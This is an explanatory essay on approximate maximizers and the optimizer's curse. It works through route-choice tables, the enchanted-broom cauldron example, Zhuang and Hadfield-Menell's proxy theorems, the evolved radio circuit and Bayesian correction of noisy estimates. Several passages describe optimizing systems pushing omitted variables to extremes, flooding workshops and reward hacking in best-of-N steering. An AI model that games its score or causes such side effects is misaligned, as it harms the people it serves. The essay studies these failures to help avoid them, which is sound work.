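# How an approximate search for the best action goes wrong when its model of outcomes is imperfect

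## What an approximate maximizer is and where its model can be wrong

An approximate maximizer is a program that searches through actions it could take, predicts what each would lead to, scores each prediction, and, when time runs out, chooses the action with the highest score so far. Examples include some chess programs, some robot controllers, and software that has a language model write several answers to a question and shows the user only the one that scores best.

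The program's number for each action depends on predictions that are sometimes wrong, so a search for the highest number tends to find actions whose numbers are too high. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Considering more actions can therefore make the real result worse, though it can also make it better, depending on what the program searches and where its predictions fail.

### The rule

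The "max" of a function is its largest value, and the "argmax" is the input that produces it. If three job offers score 4, 7 and 6, the max is 7 and the argmax is the second offer. A program that chooses actions needs the argmax because it has to output an action rather than a score.

Actions rarely have certain results, so the program works with an expected score, which is an average weighted by probability. An action with an 80% chance of an outcome worth 10 points and a 20% chance of an outcome worth nothing has an expected score of 8. Written out in full, the rule is:

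chosen action = the a in A that maximizes Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

A is the set of available actions, and the sum runs over every possible outcome o. P(o | a) is the probability that o follows if the program does a, as estimated by the outcome model, the part of the program that makes predictions. U(o) is the number that the scoring function assigns to o. The sum is the action's predicted score. The action's true value is how good the actual result is by the standard the designers care about. True value does not appear in the formula, and the program has no access to it.

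*AI Alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2016), a set of slides for a talk at Stanford University, uses this rule with a plain argmax. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagined a robot whose job is to fill a cauldron. The robot scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. It computes the expected score of each action and outputs the action with the highest one. *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI* (Yudkowsky, 2016), a talk given at New York University in October 2016, has a shorter version. Soares's undated slides of the same title, marked as adapted from a talk by Yudkowsky, replace the robot with a broom and the argmax with "sorta-argmax".

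*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017), the transcript of a talk at Google by Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explains why the maximizer is approximate. There may be no time to evaluate every action, so a realistic program only has to push the score as high as its resources allow, even if some unexamined action would have scored higher. Soares's description leaves out how to predict accurately and search cleverly, which he called, together, "basically the whole problem of AI".

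The plain argmax was deliberate. Both men recommend asking first how one would solve a problem with an unlimited computer, because a person who cannot answer that is confused about the problem. For chess, the answer is to follow every line of play to its end and work backwards. Argmax describes the ideal machine in that exercise, which never overlooks a better action, and "sorta" allows for real machines that do. Soares's slides also apply the word to policies, which are rules that fix an action for every situation, and the formula stays the same with policies in place of actions.

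### Three places for an error

Prediction, scoring and search can each fail while the other two work. Suppose a program picks the route for a van full of glassware. The owner counts an on-time delivery as 10 points and broken glass as a loss of 20. A route's true value, averaged over many trips, is 10 times the chance of arriving on time minus 20 times the chance of breakage. Bold type marks the highest number in each of the last four columns, and a program using that column would pick the route with that number.

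| Route | Chance on time | Chance of breakage | True value | Score with a faulty map | Score that ignores breakage | Score when search stops after three routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0.60 | 0.00 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Ring road | 0.70 | 0.01 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 7.0 | **6.8** |
| Back lanes | 0.50 | 0.02 | 4.6 | **9.1** | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Motorway | 0.90 | 0.02 | **8.6** | 8.6 | 9.0 | not examined |
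| Farm track | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 1.5 | **9.5** | not examined |

When every part works correctly, the van takes the motorway, but a prediction error can send it down the back lanes instead. Suppose the map doesn't show that a bridge on the lanes is closed. The outcome model then puts the chance of arriving on time by that route at 0.95, when it is really 0.50. The predicted score for the lanes comes out at 9.1, so the van takes them, but their true value is 4.6.

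In the next column the map is right, and the program correctly predicts that the farm track breaks the glass two times in five. The scoring function counts only punctuality, so the van takes the track anyway. In the last column both prediction and scoring are right, but the program runs out of time after three routes, and the owner gets 6.8 where 8.6 was available. This is search error, the mildest of the failures here because the owner still gets what the program predicted.

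The failures also interact. Suppose the program still has the faulty map and examines the routes in order. The true value of its choice is 6.0 after one route and 6.8 after two. The third route, the back lanes, raises the predicted score to 9.1 but lowers the true value to 4.6, and examining the remaining two routes changes nothing. If the back lanes were last in the list, the program would choose the motorway after four routes and switch to the back lanes after the fifth. In either order, stopping the search before it reached the back lanes would have avoided the error in the map.

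A defect in the scoring function can stay hidden in the same way. Without the farm track, the right route, the motorway, scores highest even though the score ignores breakage. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the abridged transcript of the Stanford talk, makes the same point about the cauldron: if "full" and "empty" were the robot's only options, the narrow score would do little harm, because the result people wanted would still score highest. Problems arise when the robot has more options.

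Model error is the difference between an action's predicted score and its true value. It can come from the prediction or from the scoring function, and the final score alone doesn't show which. Separating the two causes requires looking at the prediction itself, as Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) did for a simulated robot arm in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. Their program scores each candidate movement by adding half of its safety score to half of its task-progress score. Suppose one movement has a predicted safety score of −0.2, because the program predicts a broken safety rule, and a progress score of 0.6. Its total is 0.2, which beats the 0.15 of a perfectly safe movement with a progress score of 0.3. Khattar and colleagues call this an accepted unsafe choice, and the weights alone can cause it even when the prediction is flawless. In a missed unsafe choice,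 the program predicts no violation but one occurs. A heavier weight on safety would stop the first movement from winning, but it wouldn't help with a violation that the program fails to predict.

In a footnote, Soares argues that false predictions are a milder fault than a wrong scoring function. A program with a false picture of the world scores badly by its own scoring function, so whatever process tunes it toward higher scores also tends to correct the picture, and in the meantime the false picture makes its plans less effective. That process doesn't correct a wrong scoring function. The van example fits this argument fairly well. A few weeks of late deliveries would move the back lanes down the list if someone fed the arrival times back into the program. No amount of broken glass would lower the farm track's score of 9.5. But a program that chooses only once, or never receives the results,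 keeps its faulty map, and its search picks out the very spot where the map is wrong.

### Two ways of searching

"Looking through some of the actions" covers quite different procedures. The simplest is best-of-N, which has three steps:

1. Draw N candidates from a fixed source, the base distribution, for instance by having a language model write N answers to one question.
2. Compute a predicted score for each.
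3. Return the candidate with the highest score.

The procedure draws each candidate independently, as the algorithm in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) specifies, so the scores of the first nine candidates do not affect the tenth. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the procedure as a Monte Carlo search, which means it searches by random sampling. It is attractive in practice because it needs no extra training and developers can add it to almost any model.

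Best-of-N can only return something the source produced. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, therefore notes that whether it finds a rare output that the scorer wrongly rates highly depends on how often the source produces such outputs and on the number of draws. If the source produces the bad output with probability p, at least one of N draws contains it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For an output that turns up once in a thousand draws, that is about 1% with ten draws, 10% with a hundred and 63% with a thousand. A developer who tests the system with ten draws will almost certainly miss this output, though it will probably appear when the system runs with a thousand.

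Directed search uses the scores of earlier candidates to decide where to look next. The simplest form, hill climbing, starts with one candidate, makes a small change, keeps the change if the score goes up, and repeats. A genetic algorithm does something similar with a population of candidates. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), used one to design electronic circuits. Each candidate was a string of switch settings that defined a circuit. The algorithm ranked the circuits by score and gave higher-ranked ones a better chance of becoming parents. It then made new strings by cutting two parents at one point and joining the pieces, carried the best circuits over unchanged, and began the next round.

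A directed search can find candidates that independent draws would practically never hit. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell wanted to build oscillators, circuits whose output swings back and forth at a steady frequency, from a handful of transistors. Such a network oscillates only at precise operating points, which random wiring is extremely unlikely to produce. A genetic algorithm has trouble finding them too, because a population in which nothing oscillates gives it no better candidates to build on. Layzell ran into this problem in preliminary experiments that rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, so he began to reward any strong output signal, even noise, to get the process started. Directed search needs partial credit of this sort to guide it, so an error in an early candidate's score also affects the choice of later candidates. This cannot happen in best-of-N, because it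 draws its candidates independently.

### What "bounded" can mean

People may call a search bounded because it examines few options, because it stops at the first option that is good enough, or because it stays near familiar options, the kind of thing people already do and whose results they roughly know. Soares's term "sorta-argmax" implies only that the program examines fewer options than there are, so a program that fits the term isn't necessarily moderate.

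A program that stops at a "good enough" plan can still take extreme actions, although the rule sounds more moderate. The entry *soft optimizer* on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, gives the example of a program that must paint one car pink and may accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. An ordinary plan meets that threshold, but so does one that uses enormous resources to reach a 99.999999% chance. The program carries out whichever acceptable plan it finds first.

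Likewise, a small computing budget limits the effort spent choosing an action but not the size of the action's effects. If the van's program has time to examine only one route, and the farm track is first on its list, the van still goes down the farm track. The entry also describes a more far-fetched case, in which a capable machine finds that the way to finish a task with the least effort is to build a second machine that maximizes without restraint. Wahi notes a more ordinary case in the instructions that developers write for language models. One added line can change a model's behavior a lot, while a long addition may barely change it, so limiting the length of an edit doesn't limit its consequences.

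Best-of-N is a partial exception, because the number of draws limits how far the results can stray from the source. Wahi cites a bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-N, the divergence is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.4 for ten draws and 5.9 for a thousand, so the limit loosens slowly as N grows. Staying close to the source protects people only if the scores there are accurate or the errors do little harm. If the source itself produces a wrongly overrated answer one time in five, ten draws will contain at least one in about 89% of cases, and the program will return it whenever no other answer scores higher.

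### The circuit that worked as a radio

Bird and Layzell's experiment is a popular example of a search that surprised its designers, but the surprise did not come from a wrong prediction by the program.

The circuits were built on a board that Layzell had made, a triangular grid of electronic switches that components plug into. The components were ten transistors, and a computer wired up each candidate circuit in under a millisecond by setting the switches. The goal was a circuit that oscillated at 25 kHz without the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the timing. The equipment sampled each candidate's output 20 times over 2 milliseconds, and the score combined the signal's amplitude with a term that rewarded a steady frequency close to the target. At or below 60 Hz, a circuit earned credit for amplitude alone, so that hum from the 50 Hz mains supply would not count as oscillation.

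Half of the 20 runs succeeded and came within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored highly, but on an oscilloscope they showed only a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency jumped about. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory rather than oscillating themselves, and the waves happened to be stable enough for 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The copper tracks on the board served as the aerial. The designers had guarded against interference from mains hum, but not from these radio waves.

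Soares uses the story to argue that even simple hill climbing in a very small space of solutions can find one its programmers never imagined. This bears directly on whether small searches are safe. The retelling gets some details wrong, but the argument still holds. In the retelling, the algorithm ignores a capacitor on the chip and replays a signal from the test device, whereas Bird and Layzell set out to do without capacitors and traced the signal to nearby PCs.

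However, the case is weaker evidence about faulty outcome models than its fame suggests, because the program had no outcome model. It built each circuit and measured it, so the signal behind each score was physically there. The errors were in the designers' expectations and the scoring rule. The designers thought of the transistors as the working parts, but the circuits the search found also used the switches, the board and the air in the room. The scoring rule gave credit for amplified noise and counted 2 milliseconds of steady signal as a sign of an oscillator. One could loosely call that last assumption a prediction about how the circuit would go on behaving, but people had built that prediction into the test, and a better simulator would not have fixed it.

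The same laboratory also produced a real model error, in the opposite direction. To work out how the successful oscillators functioned, Bird and Layzell simulated one with all the stray capacitance they expected the physical circuit to have. The simulation did not oscillate. If the genetic algorithm had taken its scores from that simulation, it would have given low scores to circuits that worked on the bench. With an error of that kind, the designers lose a good option and may never learn of it. An error that makes an action's score too high, by contrast, makes a program that looks for the highest score more likely to choose that action.

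## The enchanted broom: how a modest goal leads to extreme action

Soares took his main example of an approximate maximizer from the Disney film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. Soares imagines that Mickey enchanted the broom by writing a program with the same scoring rule as Yudkowsky's robot, 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one. Soares calls the film's outcome "pretty realistic", even though the goal sounds modest, with only one cauldron to fill and no reward for extra water. Yudkowsky, who also refers to the film, admits that a cartoon proves nothing, so the argument depends on the arithmetic behind the example.

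### What one more bucket is worth

Suppose the broom can fill the cauldron once and stop, which leaves it full with a probability of 99.9%. The other 0.1% covers the mishaps Soares mentions, a leak in the cauldron or "full" turning out to mean slightly above the brim. The broom could also pour all night, which guards against both mishaps and raises the probability to 99.99%, but floods the workshop. The flood doesn't affect the score, so pouring all night wins by 0.0009, with an expected score of 0.9999 compared with 0.999.

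Soares writes Mickey's scoring with the same 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one, but adds −10 for a flooded workshop, +0.2 if the result is funny, −1,000,000 if someone dies, and many more entries. If we count only the cauldron and the flood, filling once has a true value of 0.999, and pouring all night has 0.9999 − 10 = −9.0001.

A very small penalty would have changed the broom's choice. If the score subtracts d points for a flood, pouring all night scores 0.9999 − d, which is below 0.999 when d exceeds 0.0009. If the flood only has probability q, d must exceed 0.0009/q, so a 1% risk requires a penalty above 0.09. With Mickey's figure of 10, the broom would reject the extra 0.0009 if the chance of a flood were above 0.009%.

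Mickey could therefore have set the penalty for a flood 10,000 times too low and still have kept his floor dry. It flooded because the penalty was zero. Adding a penalty for floods would not stop the broom from draining the well or waking the neighbours, because the penalty for everything else he forgot to list would still be zero.

The broom would flood the workshop even if its predictions were perfect. The outcome model might forecast the depth of the water on the floor to the millimetre, but the scoring function doesn't use that forecast. Similarly, the van takes the farm track when its score ignores breakage.

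Yudkowsky adds that such a score sets no limit on effort, since the probability can always go a little higher. He imagines a machine with galactic-scale technology dumping huge volumes of water on the cauldron for a minute gain. A real computer using standard double-precision arithmetic would stop somewhere, because it can't represent any number between roughly 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ and 1, so plans that close to certainty would tie. A penalty for effort would be a more useful limit, because each extra nine in the probability adds only a tenth as much to the score as the one before. If every night of pouring subtracted 0.0001 points, the broom would take the step from 99.9% to 99.99%, which gains 0.0009, but not the step to 99.999%, which gains 0.00009. The penalty wouldn't reliably limit the damage, because some very damaging plans, such as opening a sluice gate, take little effort.

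### What a wrong outcome model adds

With perfect predictions, a flood penalty of 0.01 would be more than enough to stop the broom from flooding the workshop. But suppose the outcome model greatly overestimates the chance of a leak and predicts that filling once succeeds only 95% of the time, while pouring all night succeeds 99.9% of the time. The predicted benefit of pouring all night rises from 0.0009 to 0.049, which is more than the penalty, so the broom floods the workshop to make up for a leak that almost certainly doesn't exist.

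Raising the penalty to Mickey's 10 solves this if the outcome model predicts the flood. A full cauldron is worth 1 point, so a mistake about the cauldron can make pouring look at most 1 point better, and any penalty above 1 point outweighs that if the flood is certain. But a model that tracks the water in the cauldron and has no variable for water on the floor gives every plan a zero chance of flooding, so the size of the penalty makes no difference.

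In every row below, the true values are 0.999 for filling once and −9.0001 for pouring all night. Bold marks the plan the program chooses.

| Outcome model | Flood penalty in the score | Predicted score, fill once | Predicted score, pour all night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | none | 0.999 | **0.9999** |
| Accurate | 0.01 | **0.999** | 0.9899 |
| Exaggerates the leak | 0.01 | 0.95 | **0.989** |
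| Exaggerates the leak | 10 | **0.95** | −9.001 |
| No variable for water on the floor | 10 | 0.999 | **0.9999** |

The top and bottom rows have the same predicted scores, although Mickey forgot the flood in one and remembered it in the other. A few uneventful days would correct the exaggerated leak, which fits Soares's view that wrong predictions are less dangerous than wrong goals. The missing variable is harder to correct, because a model with no variable for water on the floor cannot record the flood even after it happens.

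### Variables that the score omits

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general pattern behind the flood in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, he wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

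This happens because giving up an omitted variable doesn't lower the score. If giving up a little of it raises the score even slightly, and giving up more raises it further, the best plan gives up all of it. *Edge instantiation*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, gives an example. Bill Hibbard once suggested giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile and training them with pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that the result would be a universe tiled with tiny molecular smiley faces. The score depends on the number of faces but not their size. With a fixed amount of material, halving the material in each face doubles the number of faces, so the count is highest when every face is as small as it can be.

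Russell was right to write "often" rather than "always", because the extreme value comes from a trade-off between the omitted variable and the score, and not every omitted variable involves one. The colour of the buckets doesn't affect the chance of a full cauldron, so the search doesn't push it in any direction. Some omitted variables even improve along with the score. If the broom mends cracks to keep the cauldron full, Mickey ends up with a better cauldron.

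*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model of a person and a robot to work out when the trade-off becomes harmful. The state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something the person wants more of. The person's utility U, which represents true value, is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are finite, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the constraint function C is also continuous and rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The robot receives a proxy, a continuous scoring function that depends on only J of the L attributes and rises with each of those. The robot, which makes no prediction errors, then changes the world gradually within these limits, and the proxy approaches the highest value it can reach.

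Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a fixed state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum in that state. The robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been the best one for the proxy.

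Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this result need not be bad, and their second theorem gives the conditions under which it becomes arbitrarily bad. For every utility level u, however low, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and utility of at least u must be compact, which here means that it contains its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. The condition holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy and every omitted attribute, optimization eventually brings the person's utility down to any given u or below, provided that the attribute's minimum is low enough.

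Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose each attribute has a minimum of zero, revenue and engagement start at 3, and diversity and well-being start at 6.4, so the squares add up to about 100. True value is then about 18.8. As the robot shifts resources evenly toward revenue and engagement, true value first rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 6 to 14.1.

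A fall to 14.1 is a loss but hardly a catastrophe, because the minimum of zero limits the damage. A service that started with all four attributes at 3, for a total of 12, would even end up better off. The philosopher Sven Neth makes this objection to the second theorem in *Against Proxy Optimization*. The theorem shows that optimization would be disastrous if the minimums were low enough, but they may not be. Neth also objects that the compactness condition rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although optimizing a proxy can do harm even when there is such a limit.

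Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance instead. It holds when some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. By the first theorem, a robot that settles on the best state for its proxy then leaves the person worse off than before. The broom example seems to meet the condition. The floor starts dry, and Mickey values a dry workshop with an empty cauldron at 0 and a flooded one with a full cauldron at −9. Whether the cauldron is full is uncertain, but Neth notes that attributes can stand for expected values, so the probability of a full cauldron can be an attribute. The example fits less well with the assumption that more flooding always raises this probability a little. If ankle-deep water makes a full cauldron as likely as waist-deep water does, a search for the highest probability need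 not flood the workshop any deeper.

These results also concern a robot that optimizes completely. Neth stresses that they describe the long run and give no rate, so a designer can't use them to determine whether a search that stops early has stopped at the good state at 20 or after outcomes have started to get worse.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss disappears if the robot keeps every omitted attribute unchanged, because any gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in utility. They expect this to be hard to build, since the omitted attributes may be numerous and unknown. Yudkowsky had considered a similar fix for the cauldron example, subtracting a measure of the robot's total impact from its score, but found a problem with each measure he considered. One measure counts the things an action disturbs. It fails once the robot's model includes gravity, because moving any object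 then disturbs every other object, so all actions receive the same penalty. Another adds up how far things end up from where they would have been had the robot done nothing. Under that measure, a robot that cures a patient's cancer can reduce its penalty by making sure the patient dies anyway, which keeps the death statistics the same.

### Why a weight limit and a threshold may fail

Yudkowsky's broader hypothesis, which he calls edge instantiation, is that for most goals people might write down, the highest-scoring solution lies at an extreme edge of the possibilities, where it looks to people like a very strange version of what they asked for, or not like it at all. Ambiguity alone wouldn't have this effect. A plan drawn at random from those that satisfy an ambiguous "fill the cauldron" would surprise Mickey now and then, but a search for the highest-scoring plan surprises him systematically.

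Yudkowsky expects that limiting the machine to moving 50 kilograms of material in total would not fix the problem. In the scenario on Arbital, the machine moves less than 50 kilograms to build smaller machines, which build further machines that flood the workshop. When designers forbid one extreme plan, the highest-scoring plan that remains is likely to be extreme too.

Whether that happens depends on what the machine can do. Four 12-litre buckets of water weigh 48 kilograms, so a broom that can only carry water would bring four buckets and stop, and the rule would work. To get around the rule, the machine must be able to build other machines, and its search must find that plan. Mickey could extend the limit to anything the machine builds, but then the machine might crack a water pipe and let the water flow in without anything carrying it. Designers have to anticipate each plan they want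 a rule to block, and they can't do that reliably when the machine searches through more plans than they can imagine.

The other repair is to have the program accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Putting the threshold in the score itself, with 1 point for at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, doesn't help, because that kind of score led to the choice between 0.999 and 0.9999. With the threshold on expected score, filling once passes, but so does pouring all night, as the extreme plan did in the pink car example. The threshold doesn't determine which of the two the program carries out.

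Which actions pass a threshold also depends on the outcome model. If the model exaggerates the leak, filling once has a predicted score of 0.95 and fails, while pouring all night has a predicted score of 0.999 and passes. A rule that Mickey adopted to keep the broom moderate would then force it to cause a flood.

Yudkowsky's deeper reason for doubting thresholds is that a program has many stages, and the extreme plan may return if even one of them maximizes something. The example on Arbital is a stage that suggests plans while using as little disk space as possible. This could easily go wrong, because "keep pouring" is a shorter instruction than "pour four buckets, then stop". If the stage suggests its shortest plans first, the program tests the endless plan against the threshold before the one that stops, and the endless plan passes.

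The claim that any one maximizing stage is enough to cause harm is too strong if taken literally. A stage that minimizes the water moved would select a plan to carry four buckets. A stage that compresses old log files doesn't affect the choice of plan, so it would do no harm unless it could take actions of its own. A maximizing stage does harm when it affects what the machine does and the quantity it maximizes trades off against something people care about, so Russell's "often" applies here too. Designers still can't tell whether a program is safe by inspecting only its main goal. Soares draws that conclusion in his slides, where he asks for goals bounded in space, time and effort, with nothing open-ended in any subroutine.

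Yudkowsky doesn't consider the problem unsolvable. Possible solutions on Arbital include a score that covers everything people care about, a workable preference for low impact, and limited optimization, which includes a proposal called quantilizers.

### Twenty plans or a million

In every example so far, the flood was among the plans that the program examined. An approximate maximizer can't choose a plan it never finds, so the argument also assumes that the search finds the extreme plan. People easily miss this assumption because their own search leaves out so many plans. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay about a wish-granting machine, someone asks for help getting their mother out of a burning building. The wish sounds safe because it wouldn't even occur to a human helper to blow up the building, though that would also get her out.

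Suppose the broom draws plans at random, as in best-of-N. One plan in ten amounts to pouring without stopping. One in 100,000 has the broom build more brooms, and this plan has the highest predicted score. A broom that considers twenty plans has an 88% chance of finding at least one endless-pouring plan and a 0.02% chance of finding a broom-building plan. A broom that considers a million plans will almost certainly find both. The short search therefore protects well against broom-building but very little against the flood in the film, which a simple plan can cause.

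Directed search changes these figures. If each extra bucket slightly raises the predicted score, hill climbing can start with a plan for four buckets and add one at a time, reaching twenty-four buckets and a wet floor after twenty steps. But it could miss the plan to build a broom even after a million steps, because a partly built broom carries no water, so the intermediate plans don't raise the predicted score.

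A longer search can also find harmless improvements. The broom might seal the seams of the cauldron and measure the water level, and reach 99.999% with a dry floor. If that plan were among the twenty, it could well win. But a search of a million plans probably also includes combinations. Sealing the seams and pouring all night scores at least as well as sealing alone, unless the two interfere, so the winning plan tends to include every precaution that adds anything to the score. Damage earns no points, but some precautions cause it, and the score doesn't penalize them for it.

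Arbital calls it a "context change problem" when a goal looks safe at first but becomes dangerous once the machine gains new options or searches more widely, even if the scoring function stays the same.

Choosing well among a million plans also takes very accurate predictions, since the original argument depends on a difference of 0.0009 in the probability of success. If the outcome model's estimates are typically off by 0.01, the program can't reliably distinguish a 99.9% plan from a 99.99% one. When a million plans are nearly equal, the one with the highest estimate is very likely to be overrated, an effect called the optimizer's curse. These errors don't make the broom more moderate, because it still ignores the floor when it chooses. Mickey may get a flooded workshop and no better chance of a full cauldron.

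## Picking the best of many noisy estimates

The optimizer's curse can occur even when the outcome model is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and analysed it for estimates that are right on average. Any one estimate may be too high or too low, but the errors cancel out over many repetitions. When a decision maker takes the option with the highest estimate, however, that estimate is too high on average, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to be chosen.

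Suppose three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average and gets 0.

In the general case, the winning estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for the best option, which on average equals that option's true value. So the winning estimate is, on average, at least the best true value available, and the chosen option can't be worth more than that. If errors can make another option's estimate exceed the best option's, the winning estimate is too high on average. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias from Jensen's inequality and relates it to overfitting, in which a statistical model fits its own data better than new data.

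When N options are equally good and the errors in their estimates are normal and independent, the expected overestimate is the standard deviation of the errors times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) also uses this formula.

| Number of options | Expected overestimate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
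| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

Examining 100,000 times as many options only about triples the overestimate. The independence of the errors matters, because an error that adds two points to every option doesn't change which one ranks highest.

The curse also weakens when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper considers three options with evenly spaced true values. When the gap is one standard deviation, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average. When the gap is three standard deviations, the figures are 98% and 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation.

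Economists call a version of this in auctions the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* cites a review of classroom auctions in which people bid on a jar worth $8.00 and the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made part of the profit that theory predicted, which fits the overestimate's growth with N. The review also covers the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. That gap suggests that the companies' estimates differed widely, but the jar is better evidence of overbidding because the experimenters knew its value.

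### When the worst options have the noisiest estimates

Besides making people too optimistic, the curse can make them choose badly if some estimates are much noisier than others. In an example from Yudkowsky, five actions are worth 10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. Another five are worth −20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. All ten estimates are unbiased.

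The highest estimate among the good actions averages about 12.3. A bad action beats that if its error exceeds about 32 points, or 0.32 standard deviations, which happens 37% of the time. The chance that all five bad actions fall short is 0.63 to the fifth power, or about 10%, so a bad action is chosen about 90% of the time. The winning estimate averages about 99, but the chosen action is worth about −17 on average. Picking one of the ten at random would average −5.

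A larger search makes this worse, even if the mix of good and bad actions stays the same:

| Actions of each kind | Chance that a bad action wins | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | −1.5 |
| 5 | 90% | −17.1 |
| 10 | 99% | −19.7 |

### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value. Suppose that, before it sees any estimates, the program believes that true values are normally distributed around m with a standard deviation of τ. It then gets an estimate V whose error has a standard deviation of σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a true value μ is now proportional to

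exp(−(μ − m)² / 2τ²) × exp(−(V − μ)² / 2σ²)

The first factor is largest when μ is near m, and the second when μ is near V. Their product is another normal curve, with its peak where (μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ². The mean of a normal curve is at its peak, so solving for μ gives the expected true value:

corrected estimate = m + r × (V − m), where r = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The fraction r is the estimate's reliability. If the error is small compared with the spread of true values, r is close to 1 and the estimate hardly moves. If the error is large, r is close to 0 and the estimate moves almost all the way to m.

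In Yudkowsky's example, the ten true values have a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 15. Using these as the prior, r is 0.98 for the precise estimates and 0.022 for the noisy ones. A good action's estimate of 12.3 shrinks to 12.0, while a bad action's estimate of 96 shrinks to −2.8. To be chosen, a bad action would now need an estimate of about 768, nearly eight standard deviations of noise above its true value.

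If the prior and the error sizes are right, the corrected estimate of the chosen option is not too high on average. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay that popularized the correction, objected that the corrected estimates have the same problem as the raw ones. The raw estimates are unbiased when the true values are held fixed, but a program has to choose using the estimates, without access to the true values. Each corrected estimate is an option's average true value given all the raw estimates. Those raw estimates also determine which option the program picks, so the choice adds no information, and the expected true value of the chosen option is still its corrected estimate.

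If every option has the same prior and the same reliability, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged, so the decision maker picks the same option but expects less from it. A fresh, independent estimate of the winner would then also give an unbiased forecast, without needing a prior; *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) discusses this approach. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomized experiments, finds that the best correction depends on whether the decision maker wants better forecasts or better choices.

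The harder objection is that the prior and the error sizes are estimates too, and Yudkowsky expects a wide search to find whatever flaws they contain. Suppose the program wrongly believes that the error size for one of the five bad actions is 2 instead of 100. It then hardly shrinks its estimate for that action, and chooses the action about 37% of the time. If it makes this mistake about all five, the correction has almost no effect, and the program again chooses a bad action 90% of the time.

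Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, argues that Bayesian methods usually need at least one of their hypotheses to be true to offer strong guarantees. A program in a world much more complicated than itself can't count on that. Demski doubts that a broad prior is enough to fix this, because a mixture of slightly wrong scoring functions is itself a slightly wrong scoring function. *AISC team report*, by participants in the research program AI Safety Camp, adds that in practice the best actions are usually unlike the ones people have data on, so the search has to rely most heavily on its prior when judging them.

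### What a small error can cost

If every action's predicted score is within e of its true value, the action with the highest predicted score is at most 2e worse than the best action. If the search stops early, at an action whose predicted score is within d of the highest, that action is at most 2e + d worse than the best one.

This follows from three bounds. The chosen action's true value is at least its predicted score minus e. That predicted score is at least the best action's predicted score minus d, because no action scores more than d higher. The best action's predicted score is at least its true value minus e. So the chosen action's true value is at most 2e + d below the best action's.

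The program can lose the full amount. If e = 1, an action worth 10 and an action worth 8 might both score 9. The program could then pick the one worth 8 and lose 2 points.

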